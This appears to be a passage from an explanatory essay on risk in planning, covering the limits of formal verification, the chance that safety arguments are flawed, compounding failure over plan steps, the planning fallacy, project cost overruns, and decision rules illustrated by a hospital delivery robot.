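The Foundation admits that another assumption is false. The proof that secrets don't leak covers only the channels in the model, which leaves out leaks through the timing of operations. The Foundation also asks readers to trust that its developers listed all the conditions needed for one part of the proof about memory, because the proof checker doesn't require the list to be complete. If a cosmic ray changed a value in memory, the proof would no longer apply to what the machine did next. The Foundation concludes that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world", which is close to what Fetzer said.

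Developers can sometimes shorten the list of assumptions. In 2009 they had to assume that the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, was correct. On supported processors, automatic tools now check the compiler's output, so the proof no longer depends on the compiler being free of bugs. Other assumptions are harder to remove. Heiser notes that a specification may be the wrong one, and that nobody can prove it has every property people expect, because their expectations are informal. For example, a robot might provably deliver medicine to the room named in its order, even though the order names the wrong room.

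Work on seL4 continues, but its proofs don't cover everything. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors is now complete, and so is a correctness proof on RISC-V processors for a version that gives critical tasks their share of processor time. According to Heiser, the main proofs still apply only to a single processor core. In 2026 the Foundation released version 17.0.0, which fixed problems in unverified versions of the kernel. For the release, developers also audited the parts of verified versions that the proofs don't cover. The AI company Anthropic had reported a number of the problems, and some of the changes affected security.

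So people found faults where the proofs give no assurance, as one would expect from Fetzer's argument. There is also some evidence that the proofs work in practice. At the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference, the US defence research agency DARPA invited people to take over a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded. This evidence is modest because a short contest can't show how the drone would fare against years of attacks.

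A proof about one component may also be weak evidence about the whole system. In a keynote summary in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan warns that each component can behave exactly as proven while the system remains unpredictable. For example, the hospital robot could run on seL4 and still follow an outdated map.

### The chance that an argument is flawed

If a proof or a risk estimate may rest on a mistake, the agent should include that possibility in its own estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for doing so. Let *X* be the event that people fear and *A* the argument that it is unlikely. Then

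P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A* sound) × P(*A* sound) + P(*X* given *A* flawed) × P(*A* flawed).

A safety report supplies only P(*X* given *A* sound). Suppose it puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is 1 in 10,000. The reader's estimate should then be

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000001,

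or about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure. If the disaster did happen, the odds would be about 100 to 1 that the report was flawed. Ord and colleagues use a risk of 1 in 1,000 if the report is flawed, which gives just over one in a million.

The correction matters mostly when the stated risk is very small. The hospital robot's estimated risk of failure is 7%. A 1 in 1,000 chance that this estimate is flawed would raise the risk only to about 7.1%, even if the delivery were certain to fail in that case.

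For a guaranteed plan, P(*X* given *A* sound) is 0, so all the risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. If there is a 1% chance that one of the assumptions behind the robot's four moves to the charger is false, and the robot would miss the charger half the time in that case, the plan's risk is 0.5%. The proof is still useful because it reduces the question to how far the robot can trust a few assumptions.

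To estimate P(*A* sound), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. When astronomers estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory might be Newton's, the model might include the asteroid's position and speed but leave out some other bodies, and the calculation would work out the path. The probability that the argument is sound is the probability that the theory is good enough, times the probability that the model is good enough given the theory, times the probability that the calculation is correct. A theory can be good enough without being exactly true, as Newton's is for many purposes. If the three probabilities are 0.999, 0.99 and 0.999, there is about a 1.2% chance that the argument has a flaw.

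### How often arguments are wrong

Ord and colleagues collected evidence about how often scientific arguments fail. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In one sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

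To estimate how often people make mistakes in simple arithmetic under pressure, they used data on drug errors in hospitals. Across several studies, a median of about 5% of drug administrations involved an error, and 15 to 40% of those errors involved the dose, so the dose was wrong about 1 to 2% of the time. They suggest that people who assess catastrophic risks are probably more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and that 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of error per simple calculation. Some errors also stay hidden for a long time. A standard search routine in Java contained a bug for nine years before anyone noticed, because it appeared only with very large lists.

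None of these figures measures exactly what the formula needs. Many seriously flawed papers are never retracted, so the retraction figure is too low, but it also includes some papers retracted for misconduct rather than honest mistakes. Most of the errors in the two journals were in rounding or copying, and many would not have changed a paper's conclusion. Hospital staff, unlike physicists, don't have months to check their work. The evidence is a reason to doubt any claim that a long, unchecked argument has less than a one in a million chance of being flawed, but it doesn't show whether the chance for a particular argument is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

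### The case of the Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One worry was that collisions could create a form of "strange matter" that turned ordinary matter into more of itself. A 1999 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars.

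That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. In 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning about the Earth's survival. Anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare. They repaired the argument with evidence about when planets form, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

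Another worry was that the Large Hadron Collider might create black holes that would swallow the Earth. In a 2008 safety analysis, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against this. Such black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise the analysis because each later argument protects against a mistake in the earlier ones.

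Ord and colleagues still thought the analysis was not enough. A disaster would have killed about 6.5 billion people, the world's population at the time, so if society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths, the total risk would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a serious flaw were 1 in 10,000, the risk of disaster if there was a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without an argument, and asked for more work on that part of the formula.

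The same figure is the weak point in Ord and colleagues' case. A flaw in a safety report doesn't make the collider dangerous, so a reader who finds one should judge the risk roughly as she should have without the report. A physicist may have good reasons to think that the chance of a new accelerator destroying the planet is far below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues would answer that these reasons should appear in the argument, where others can check them. The collider's safe operation since then does little to settle the disagreement, because nearly everyone would expect it whether the risk was one in a million or one in a trillion.

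### Objections to the formula

Doubt about an argument does not always raise the estimated risk. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses a lottery in which Bob is one of a billion players. The usual reasoning gives him a one in a billion chance of winning. That reasoning may be flawed, for example because someone has rigged the draw, but there is no more reason to think that a flaw would favour Bob than anyone else. Even if the reasoning is flawed, his chance is still one in a billion, so the overall estimate doesn't change.

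The essay contrasts this with a model that gives a politician a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election. If the model is broken, the reader has no information about the election and should return to an estimate of about 50%. With a 1% chance that the model is broken, the politician's probability of winning is about 99.5%. The effect of a possible error therefore depends on how likely the event was before the argument. The lottery reasoning only spreads probability evenly over a billion people, whereas the election model moves it far from the initial 50%.

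Even the reasoning about the lottery leaves out a possibility, according to a footnote in the essay. The organisers might decide that everyone is a winner and split the prize a billion ways. If the chance of that is greater than one in a billion, it accounts for most of Bob's probability of "winning".

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, uncertainty can raise or lower an estimate. They reply that when an argument gives an extremely low probability, almost any other figure is higher, so a flaw will usually raise the estimate. This is right for most hazards, but the lottery shows that there are exceptions. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction also shows that repairing a flaw need not raise the estimate.

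Another objection is that the formula limits how confident people should be but doesn't measure the hazard itself. The laws of physics either allow a collider to destroy the Earth or they don't, and an arithmetic error in a report doesn't change them. The formula can show that an agent shouldn't be completely confident in a guaranteed plan, and this reasonable doubt is the kind of risk that matters for choosing. But the formula can't show that the plan has a positive chance of failing.

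The formula doesn't give a minimum risk either. Suppose a second report reaches the same conclusion by a different route, and each report has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. The chance that both are flawed is then one in a million. If the risk when both are flawed is again 1 in 10,000, doubt about the reports adds only one in ten billion to the stated risk of one in a billion. More independent arguments would reduce this addition further, unless a shared error, such as a mistaken theory, affects them all. The chance of a flaw therefore supports the reading that every plan has a non-zero risk, but not the reading that this risk has a floor.

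Some readers worry that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the stated estimate of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the true estimate is one in a million. The combined estimate is still about one in ten million.

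### Possibilities that nobody has listed

The hardest part of the formula to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed, because the flaw may be something nobody has thought of. In 1954 American scientists tested a nuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, that yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. Their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied much of the energy. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, since the designers understood the relevant physics.

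The physicist Lord Kelvin was in a more difficult position when he estimated in the nineteenth century that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He calculated how long it would have taken to cool, but no one yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from within. The bomb's designers could have found their mistake by asking about each material in the bomb, but Kelvin could not have included radioactive heating in any checklist.

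An agent can still estimate how often surprises happen. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the total number of events seen. If the hospital robot has made 1,000 deliveries and three kinds of failure have each happened once, the chance that the next delivery will fail in a new way is about 3 in 1,000. This estimate doesn't require knowing what the new failure will be. But the method assumes that future events resemble past ones, so it can't help much in a new hospital, and it would not have helped with the first test of a new kind of bomb.

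In a 1921 book, the American economist Frank Knight drew an influential distinction between risk and uncertainty. He used "risk" for cases in which people can measure probabilities, either by reasoning, as with dice, or from records of similar cases, as in fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to group with others. A champagne maker who knows what share of bottles will burst can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Someone who starts a new kind of business has no comparable record, and Knight thought profit was the reward for bearing this uncertainty.

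By this standard, the 5% error rate of the robot's camera is a risk, and so is its chance of a new failure if the hospital stays much the same. The chance that a collider is dangerous for a reason no physicist has imagined is an uncertainty. Bayesians such as Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage rejected a sharp division between the two, because an agent's willingness to bet on an event, however unusual, reveals a credence in it. They have a point, since Ord and colleagues' formula requires some number for the risk given a flaw. But Knight's distinction still shows how well the evidence supports that number. In the safety report example, raising the risk given a flaw from one in a million to 1 in 100 would raise the total from about two in a billion to about one in 100,000. A reader with no record of similar cases would have little reason to prefer either figure.

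## How risk adds up over the steps of a plan

The hospital robot's delivery depends on three things going right, but longer plans can depend on hundreds. If each of 100 steps works 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, the probability that all of them work is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

So the plan will probably fail even though each step is almost sure to work. To have a 95% chance of completing all 100 steps, the agent would need to keep the risk of failure at each step to about 1 in 1,950.

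### When steps depend on one another

Multiplying the steps' chances of success also works for dependent steps if 99% is the chance that each step works given that all the earlier ones have worked. Often a planner knows only how often each step fails overall, perhaps because engineers tested each part separately. The plan's chance of success can then be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

The plan's probability of success is at most 0.99 because the plan cannot succeed more often than its first step does. The probability equals 0.99 if all the steps fail on the same occasions, for example because they share a battery that is flat on 1% of days.

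Adding the risks of the steps gives the lower limit on the chance of success. The plan fails if at least one step fails, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the steps' failure probabilities, because the sum counts an occasion with several failures more than once. Here the sum is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the chance of success could be as low as 0. This would happen if the robot had to deliver 100 full bottles and the pharmacy always left exactly one of them empty, at random. Every round would then fail, even though each bottle had only a 1% chance of being empty.

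| Steps, each 99% reliable | Lowest possible chance of success | If steps are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.99 |

Common-cause errors made it less useful for the robot to reread the door sign, but they can help a plan that needs every step to work, because failures that happen together spoil fewer attempts. Suppose a flat battery makes every step fail on 0.5% of days, and on other days each step fails independently 0.5% of the time. Each step still fails about 1% of the time, but the whole plan succeeds about 60% of the time, compared with 37% if all the failures were independent.

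### Noticing and repairing errors

These figures assume that any error ruins the plan. Suppose instead that the agent checks each step, notices 95% of its errors, and repeats the step whenever it notices one. An attempt then works with probability 0.99, fails unnoticed with probability 0.0005, and otherwise leads to another attempt. The probability that the step eventually works is

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.0005) ≈ 0.9995,

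and the probability that all 100 steps do is about 0.95. The agent needs on average only about one extra attempt in the whole plan. If it noticed half of its errors, the plan would succeed about 60% of the time, and if it noticed 99% of them, about 99% of the time.

For checking and repeating steps to work, the agent must be able to detect errors and reverse them. A robot that leaves a bottle on the wrong table can pick it up again, but it cannot take back a pill that the patient has swallowed. If the agent cannot undo one in ten of the errors it notices, the plan's chance of success falls from 95% to about 86%. A repeated step must also have a fresh chance of working, which it won't have if the gripper has jammed. Finally, the same fault must not affect both the step and the check, as it would if the robot used one outdated map to choose a room and to confirm that it had arrived.

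The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to a plan's risk. The argument's premises are about how often agents make mistakes, but whether a plan fails depends on the mistakes that nobody corrects in time.

### Goals that an agent must maintain forever

Some goals have no final step, such as an archive's goal of preserving a record forever. If the archive has a 1% risk of losing the record each year, the record has about an even chance of surviving 69 years and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000. Any constant risk above zero makes the probability of eventual failure 1.

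Eventual failure is not certain if the risk shrinks fast enough. Suppose the risk in period *n*, given no earlier failure, is 1/(*n* + 1)², so that it is 1/4 in the first period, 1/9 in the second and 1/16 in the third. The chance of getting through period *n* is

1 − 1/(*n* + 1)² = *n*(*n* + 2)/(*n* + 1)².

The product of these fractions over the first *N* periods is (*N* + 2)/(2(*N* + 1)), because most of the terms cancel. This is 3/4 after one period, 2/3 after two and about 0.55 after ten, and it approaches 1/2 as *N* grows. The chance of never failing is therefore one half, although every period carries some risk.

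Eventual failure can be certain even if the risk per period approaches zero. If the risk is 1/(*n* + 1) in period *n*, the chance of surviving *N* periods is 1/(*N* + 1), which shrinks to 0 as *N* grows. As long as no single period's risk is 1, the chance of never failing is positive exactly when the risks over all periods add up to a finite number. So eventual failure is certain if the floor reading holds for each period, but it may not be if only the non-zero reading does.

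An archive could in principle make its risk shrink in this way. Suppose each copy of a record has a 10% chance of burning each year, independently of the others, and staff replace burnt copies from the ones that remain. If the archive always keeps three copies, the yearly risk of losing them all stays at 0.1%, so it will eventually lose the record. If it starts with one copy and adds another every year, the yearly risks are 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on, and the record has an 89% chance of surviving forever. But no real archive can keep adding copies forever, and the risk of a war destroying them all would stay constant however many there were.

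### Intending each step while expecting to fail at some

An agent can be confident in each step of a plan without being confident in the whole plan. The preface paradox is a similar problem about belief. A historian has good evidence for each claim in her book but admits in the preface that at least one is false. In *A Preface Paradox for Intention*, Goldstein (2016) argues that intentions can conflict in the same way.

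In his first example, Sam spends a day choosing 100 compatible New Year's resolutions. Each seems right, but Sam knows she sometimes chooses badly. An all-knowing demon tells her that at least one is so harmful that keeping all 100 would be worse than not keeping them all. The demon offers to thwart the harmful one without telling her which it is, and Sam accepts. She now intends each of the 100 actions and also intends that at least one will not happen.

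Sam seems reasonable, but she cannot obey both of these rules:

- **Noncontradiction:** Do not intend to do something and also intend not to do it.
- **Agglomeration:** If you intend to do one thing and intend to do another, intend to do both.

Applying Agglomeration repeatedly, Sam has to intend to keep all 100 resolutions, which contradicts her intention that at least one will not happen. Goldstein defends Sam with a further rule, that people should not intend an action they believe is worse than not doing it. Each resolution passes this test individually, but all 100 together do not.

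In Goldstein's second example, Susan wants to visit 20 cathedrals in Europe but can afford tickets for only 19. She is quite sure a strike or a closure will rule one out, so she plans all 20 visits and intends to skip at least one. She cannot reasonably intend to make all 20, because she knows this is impossible.

As Goldstein notes, Sam Shpall independently discovered a close relative of this puzzle, the calendar paradox. Someone intends to do several things and does not intend to fail at any, but believes that she cannot do them all. Two rules then conflict: a person should not intend what she believes she won't do, and if she may intend each of two things, she may intend both. Someone with a full diary is in a similar position, since with 100 independent appointments, each 99% likely to go ahead, she should be 63% confident that at least one will fall through.

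Goldstein's solution is that intentions come in degrees from 0 to 1, which should obey the rules of probability. A person fully intends an action when the degree is above some threshold. Susan could intend each visit to degree 0.95 and the full tour to degree 0. If the threshold is 0.9, she fully intends each visit and also fully intends to skip at least one. With the full tour at 0, she could not intend every visit to a degree above 0.95, because her degrees of intending to skip each of the 20 cathedrals must add up to at least 1, by the same calculation as the lower limit for 100 steps.

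The theory also explains why people should not intend two things that rule each other out. The degrees of the two can add up to at most 1, so they cannot both be above a threshold of 0.5 or more. The philosopher Michael Bratman describes a video game player who aims at two targets, knowing it is impossible to hit both. Bratman thinks the player intends only to try to hit each one. Goldstein finds this plausible for two actions but much less so for 20.

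To show that degrees of intention should obey the rules of probability, Goldstein compares them with the best possible outcome. Ideally, a person would intend whatever happens in that outcome to degree 1 and everything else to degree 0. Suppose a man intends to degree 0.7 to go to the office, and also intends to degree 0.7 not to go. Whether it is best to go or not, the squared differences between his degrees and the ideal ones add up to 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. If both degrees were 0.5, the total would be 0.50 in either case, so his intentions are further from the ideal than they need to be. The argument assumes that intentions are better the more closely they match the best outcome. Someone who thinks the purpose of intentions is to settle what to do could reject this.

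Defenders of all-or-nothing intentions can say that the uncertainty belongs in Susan's credences. She either buys a train ticket for the next cathedral or she doesn't, and being 95% sure that she will get there does not make her intention partial. This view also handles a case that Goldstein admits is difficult for one version of his theory. That version measures the strength of an intention partly by how often the person would succeed in similar situations. A climber may be fully committed to reaching a summit even if she would rarely succeed. Her intention is weak by this measure, but it seems more natural to say that she fully intends to reach the summit and has a low credence that she will.

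People who treat intentions as all-or-nothing still have to give up one of the rules. They could allow a person to intend what she doesn't expect to do, but "cognitivists" cannot accept this, because they hold that intending to do something implies believing that one will do it. *Uncertainty and Intention* lists Gilbert Harman, Kieran Setiya and David Velleman among those who hold this view, and Donald Davidson, Bratman and Richard Holton among those who argue against it. Schwenkler, another cognitivist, argues that it makes sense to book a hotel for a conference only if one believes one will attend. But it also makes sense if one merely thinks it likely, especially if the hotel gives refunds.

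The simplest solution seems to be to keep all-or-nothing intentions and give up Agglomeration for long lists. Sam and Susan can then intend each item and use their credences to prepare for a likely failure. If one item does fail, Sam still benefits from the other 99 resolutions and Susan still enjoys the other 19 cathedrals. But when a plan needs all 100 steps, a single failure ruins it, so an agent that is 63% confident some step will fail has good reason to add checks or look for another plan.

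### How long people think their work will take

People often believe that their own project will go as planned even though they know that most similar projects have run late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this tendency the planning fallacy in 1979. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested it in five studies with Canadian university students.

In the first study, 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis predicted when they would submit it. They also gave one date assuming everything went as well as possible and another assuming everything went as badly as possible. The 33 who finished within the next two semesters had predicted they would take 33.9 days on average, but they took 55.5. Fewer than half of the students met even their worst-case date.

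In two further studies, students said how certain they were of finishing by their predicted time. The average times below include only the tasks that students finished.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Average certainty | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | not asked | 29.7% |
| Academic tasks | 5.8 | 10.7 | 74.1% | 37.1% |
| Non-academic tasks | 5.0 | 9.2 | 69.9% | 42.5% |
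| School project, thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 83.5% | 43.6% |

The students' confidence was well above their success rate, as it was for the quiz answers in the 1977 experiments. Their predictions were still informative, because those who expected to take longer usually did. The bias was no smaller among students who knew the researchers would check their predictions, so the students were probably not just trying to make a good impression.

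When students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish their work, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do it, 3% were about possible problems, and 7% were about past experience. They seem to have imagined everything going well. This can be misleading because, in a long plan, that outcome may be the most likely one and still be improbable. The study doesn't show that this way of thinking caused their prediction errors, though, because students who mentioned past experience were no more likely to finish on time.

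The fourth study tested a possible remedy. Students had one or two weeks to complete a one-hour computer exercise, and the computer recorded when they finished. Of those who received no special instructions, 29% finished by their predicted time. Recalling past assignments made no significant difference. Other students also had to describe how the exercise might take as long as their assignments usually did, and 60% of them finished by their predicted time. Their predictions were now too late about as often as too early, but were still wrong by about two days on average, like everyone else's.

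In the fifth study, other students predicted when participants in the fourth study would finish, and their predictions were too pessimistic by 1.7 days on average. This is a reason for caution about the advice in the essay *Planning Fallacy* to ask how long similar projects took and ignore whatever seems special about the current one. Students in the fourth study remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, but they finished this exercise several days before its deadline. If they had relied on these memories, their predictions would have been too pessimistic.

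These studies are limited because the participants were students, who often had little to lose by being late, and many of the completion times were self-reported. Missing a predicted date also doesn't mean a plan has failed. In the second study, 81% of the students with a deadline for their academic task met it, but only 39% finished by the time they had predicted. According to *Backward planning*, a later paper, researchers have found the same tendency to underestimate how long things take in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

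### How large projects turn out

Professional planners also underestimate. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compared the actual and estimated costs of 11,011 projects in 126 countries, adjusting for inflation and using the estimate from the final investment decision. The table gives seven of the paper's 23 project types.

| Type of project | Projects | Average overrun | Over budget by more than half |
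|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Across all types, 5,596 projects, or 51%, went over budget. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), an earlier overview by Flyvbjerg, says that nine out of ten megaprojects do, and *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports the same proportion for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. The new data cover many other kinds of project, and almost half of the projects are in information technology. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that planning has improved, but it does show that "nine out of ten" doesn't apply to projects in general.

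The average overrun can also be misleading. Information technology projects went over budget by 73% on average, but only 18% of them went over by more than half. If the rest came in on budget on average, this 18% must have cost about five times their estimates. A planner who budgets for the average overrun will set aside too much money for most projects and far too little for the worst ones.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think solar farms do well because they are modular. Builders repeat one small standard unit, and problems tend to stay inside the unit where they arise. Repetition should also make errors easier to notice and correct before they spread. The explanation is plausible, but the data include only 41 solar projects, which may differ from dams or nuclear plants in other ways. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also call the risk of non-modular projects "infinite". The word refers to the statistical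 curve they fitted to the overruns, since no actual project can have an infinite cost.

Missing records are another difficulty. Flyvbjerg and colleagues used only projects with good written records, and they suspect that these were better managed than most, so overruns in general may be worse. But some of their data came from auditors, who may pay more attention to projects in trouble, although the results were similar across kinds of source. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) states that every Games has gone over budget, but *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026) found reliable cost data for only 23 of the 34 Games since 1960.

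Success is much rarer if a project must also finish on time and deliver what it promised. According to the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026), only about 0.5% of more than 22,000 projects met all three targets. In a summary of their book for the Next Big Idea Club, Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner give the same final figure with the stages that lead to it. About 48% of big projects met their budget, 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the expected benefits. So about 18% of those on budget were also on time, and about 6% of those delivered the benefits:

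0.48 × 0.18 × 0.06 ≈ 0.005.

This is a harsh test of whether a plan failed, because it groups a useful railway that opened a month late with one that nobody finished. Projects with complete records may also be unusual. In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), the 327 projects with data on both costs and benefits went over budget by 53% on average, compared with 39% in the larger sample. Their benefits were 11% lower than forecast. With these figures, a project expected to bring £1.50 of benefits for every pound spent would bring about 87p, so the errors can be large enough to turn a good investment into a bad one.

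Dishonesty can cause overruns. *Survival of the Unfittest* describes misinformation about costs, benefits and risks as normal in large infrastructure projects, and Buehler and colleagues note that promoters may deliberately make optimistic forecasts to win approval. Selection can also cause overruns, even when nobody is dishonest or overconfident. Suppose ten projects would each cost £100 million, and honest estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of £20 million. If a government picks the project with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be about £69 million on average, and the project will cost about 45% more than estimated.

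Governments try to catch problems while they can still be fixed. In 2025/26 the United Kingdom had 189 projects in its major projects portfolio. Specification Online's *Most major infrastructure and construction projects require intervention to stay on track* (2026) reports that officials rated 15% of them green, 58% amber and 18% red. A red rating means that success appears unachievable because of major problems. BCIS's article of the same title points out that a red-rated project hasn't necessarily failed, because the ratings are a snapshot meant to prompt urgent fixes.

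The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) concludes that there will always be some risk of overruns, delays and lower benefits. This may be true, but records of past projects cannot establish it, because we can't tell from them whether the successful projects could have failed. They do show how often projects failed, which makes them more useful as a starting point for estimating risk. In Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data, 27% of rail projects went over budget by more than half. A city planning a £500 million line should therefore start by assuming roughly a one in four chance that it will cost more than £750 million, and revise that estimate only if it has evidence that its project is different.

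## Choosing when every option can fail

If every plan carries risk, so does doing nothing, and an agent can't choose between options just by asking whether they are risky. If the hospital robot stays in the pharmacy because its map may be out of date, the patient goes without medicine, which can be as harmful as a wrong delivery. To choose well, the robot has to compare how likely each option is to go wrong and how bad the result would be.

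Avoiding one kind of failure regardless of what else is lost is also a poor policy. *Planning with Uncertainty* describes an agent whose goal is to minimise its chance of injury in a car accident. It would never get into a car, walk down a pavement or even go to the ground floor of a building, because each slightly raises that chance. Anyone who lived like this would give up a great deal for a very small gain in safety.

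### Expected utility

The usual way to compare risky options is by their expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how good or bad an outcome is. To find an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. According to expected utility theory, people should choose the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns how to pursue one's aims.

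Suppose a correct delivery is worth 100, a failed one costs 200, and leaving the patient waiting costs 50. If the robot delivers at once, it succeeds with probability 0.93, so the expected utility is

0.93 × 100 − 0.07 × 200 = 79.

Reading the door sign three times and going with the majority raises the probability of success to about 0.972. If the extra readings cost 3 in lost time, this option is worth

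0.972 × 100 − 0.028 × 200 − 3 ≈ 89.

Now suppose the medicine is one that could kill the wrong patient, and a failed delivery costs 5,000.

| Option | Chance of success | Value if failure costs 200 | Value if failure costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at once | 93.0% | 79 | −257 |
| Read the sign three times, then deliver | 97.2% | 89 | −46 |
| Leave the patient waiting | 0% | −50 | −50 |

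With the higher penalty, delivering immediately becomes by far the worst option, and taking three readings is only slightly better than waiting. All three options now have negative values, but the robot still has to choose one, and the best is taking three readings, at −46.

The stakes also determine how sure the robot needs to be. If a failed delivery costs *C*, then delivering (without extra readings) is better than waiting when the probability of success is above

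(*C* − 50)/(*C* + 100).

This is 50% when failure costs 200 and about 97.1% when it costs 5,000. It gets closer to 100% as *C* grows but never reaches it, so no finite cost of failure makes certainty necessary.

When two options are nearly equal, a small error in the probabilities can change which is better. If the robot's map were current with probability 0.97 instead of 0.98, delivering after three readings would be worth about −97, and the robot should wait. In the cheaper case, the same error would not change the choice.

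### Other rules for choosing

One of several alternatives to maximising expected utility is to maximise the probability of success. Under this rule, the robot would read the sign three times and then deliver, because that gives the highest available success rate, 97.2%. It would do so whether the penalty for a mistake was 200, 5,000 or a million. The rule works only if all failures are about equally bad, and *Planning with Uncertainty* points out that some may be much worse than others.

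Another rule, which engineers call a chance constraint, is to choose the best option whose probability of failure is within a set limit. If the hospital allows failed deliveries at most 5% of the time, the robot may deliver after three readings. If the limit is 2%, it has to wait. This rule is useful when people can't agree on how much weight to give a death but can agree on how rare it should be. The result also depends on what they count as a failure. If leaving a patient without medicine counts, waiting always fails, and none of the three options meets the 2% limit.

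A third rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, the robot would wait even if a failed delivery lost only 200, because waiting loses only 50. Over 1,000 patients, waiting would lose 50,000 in total, while reading three times and delivering would gain about 89,000 on average, even with about 28 failed deliveries.

The worst-case rule's choice also depends on which outcomes the planner lists. Suppose the loss of 50 from waiting is an average, with 99% of patients suffering a loss of 40 and the other 1% deteriorating and suffering a loss of 1,040. The worst outcome of waiting is then far worse than the loss of 200 from a failed delivery, so a robot following the rule would deliver. If every option can fail, a planner with enough imagination can think of a disaster for each one, and the rule then gives little guidance. In robust control, planners avoid this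 problem by considering only errors up to a stated limit.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a more moderate form of caution in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In her theory, agents may reasonably differ in how much weight they give to the worse outcomes of an option. For an option with two outcomes, the value is

worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome),

where *p* is the probability of the better outcome and *r* describes the agent's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the agent is cautious, and a 97.2% chance of success counts as only about 94.5%. When failure costs 5,000, delivering after three readings is then worth

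−5,003 + 0.972² × 5,100 ≈ −185.

The rules disagree in this case:

| Rule | Deliver at once | Three readings | Wait | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected utility | −257 | −46 | −50 | Three readings |
| Highest chance of success | 93.0% | 97.2% | 0% | Three readings |
| At most 2% failed deliveries | 7.0% | 2.8% | 0% | Wait |
| Least bad worst outcome | −5,000 | −5,003 | −50 | Wait |
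| Buchak's rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*² | −589 | −185 | −50 | Wait |

If failure cost 6,000, expected utility would also favour waiting, and only the rule of maximising the chance of success would still favour delivery.

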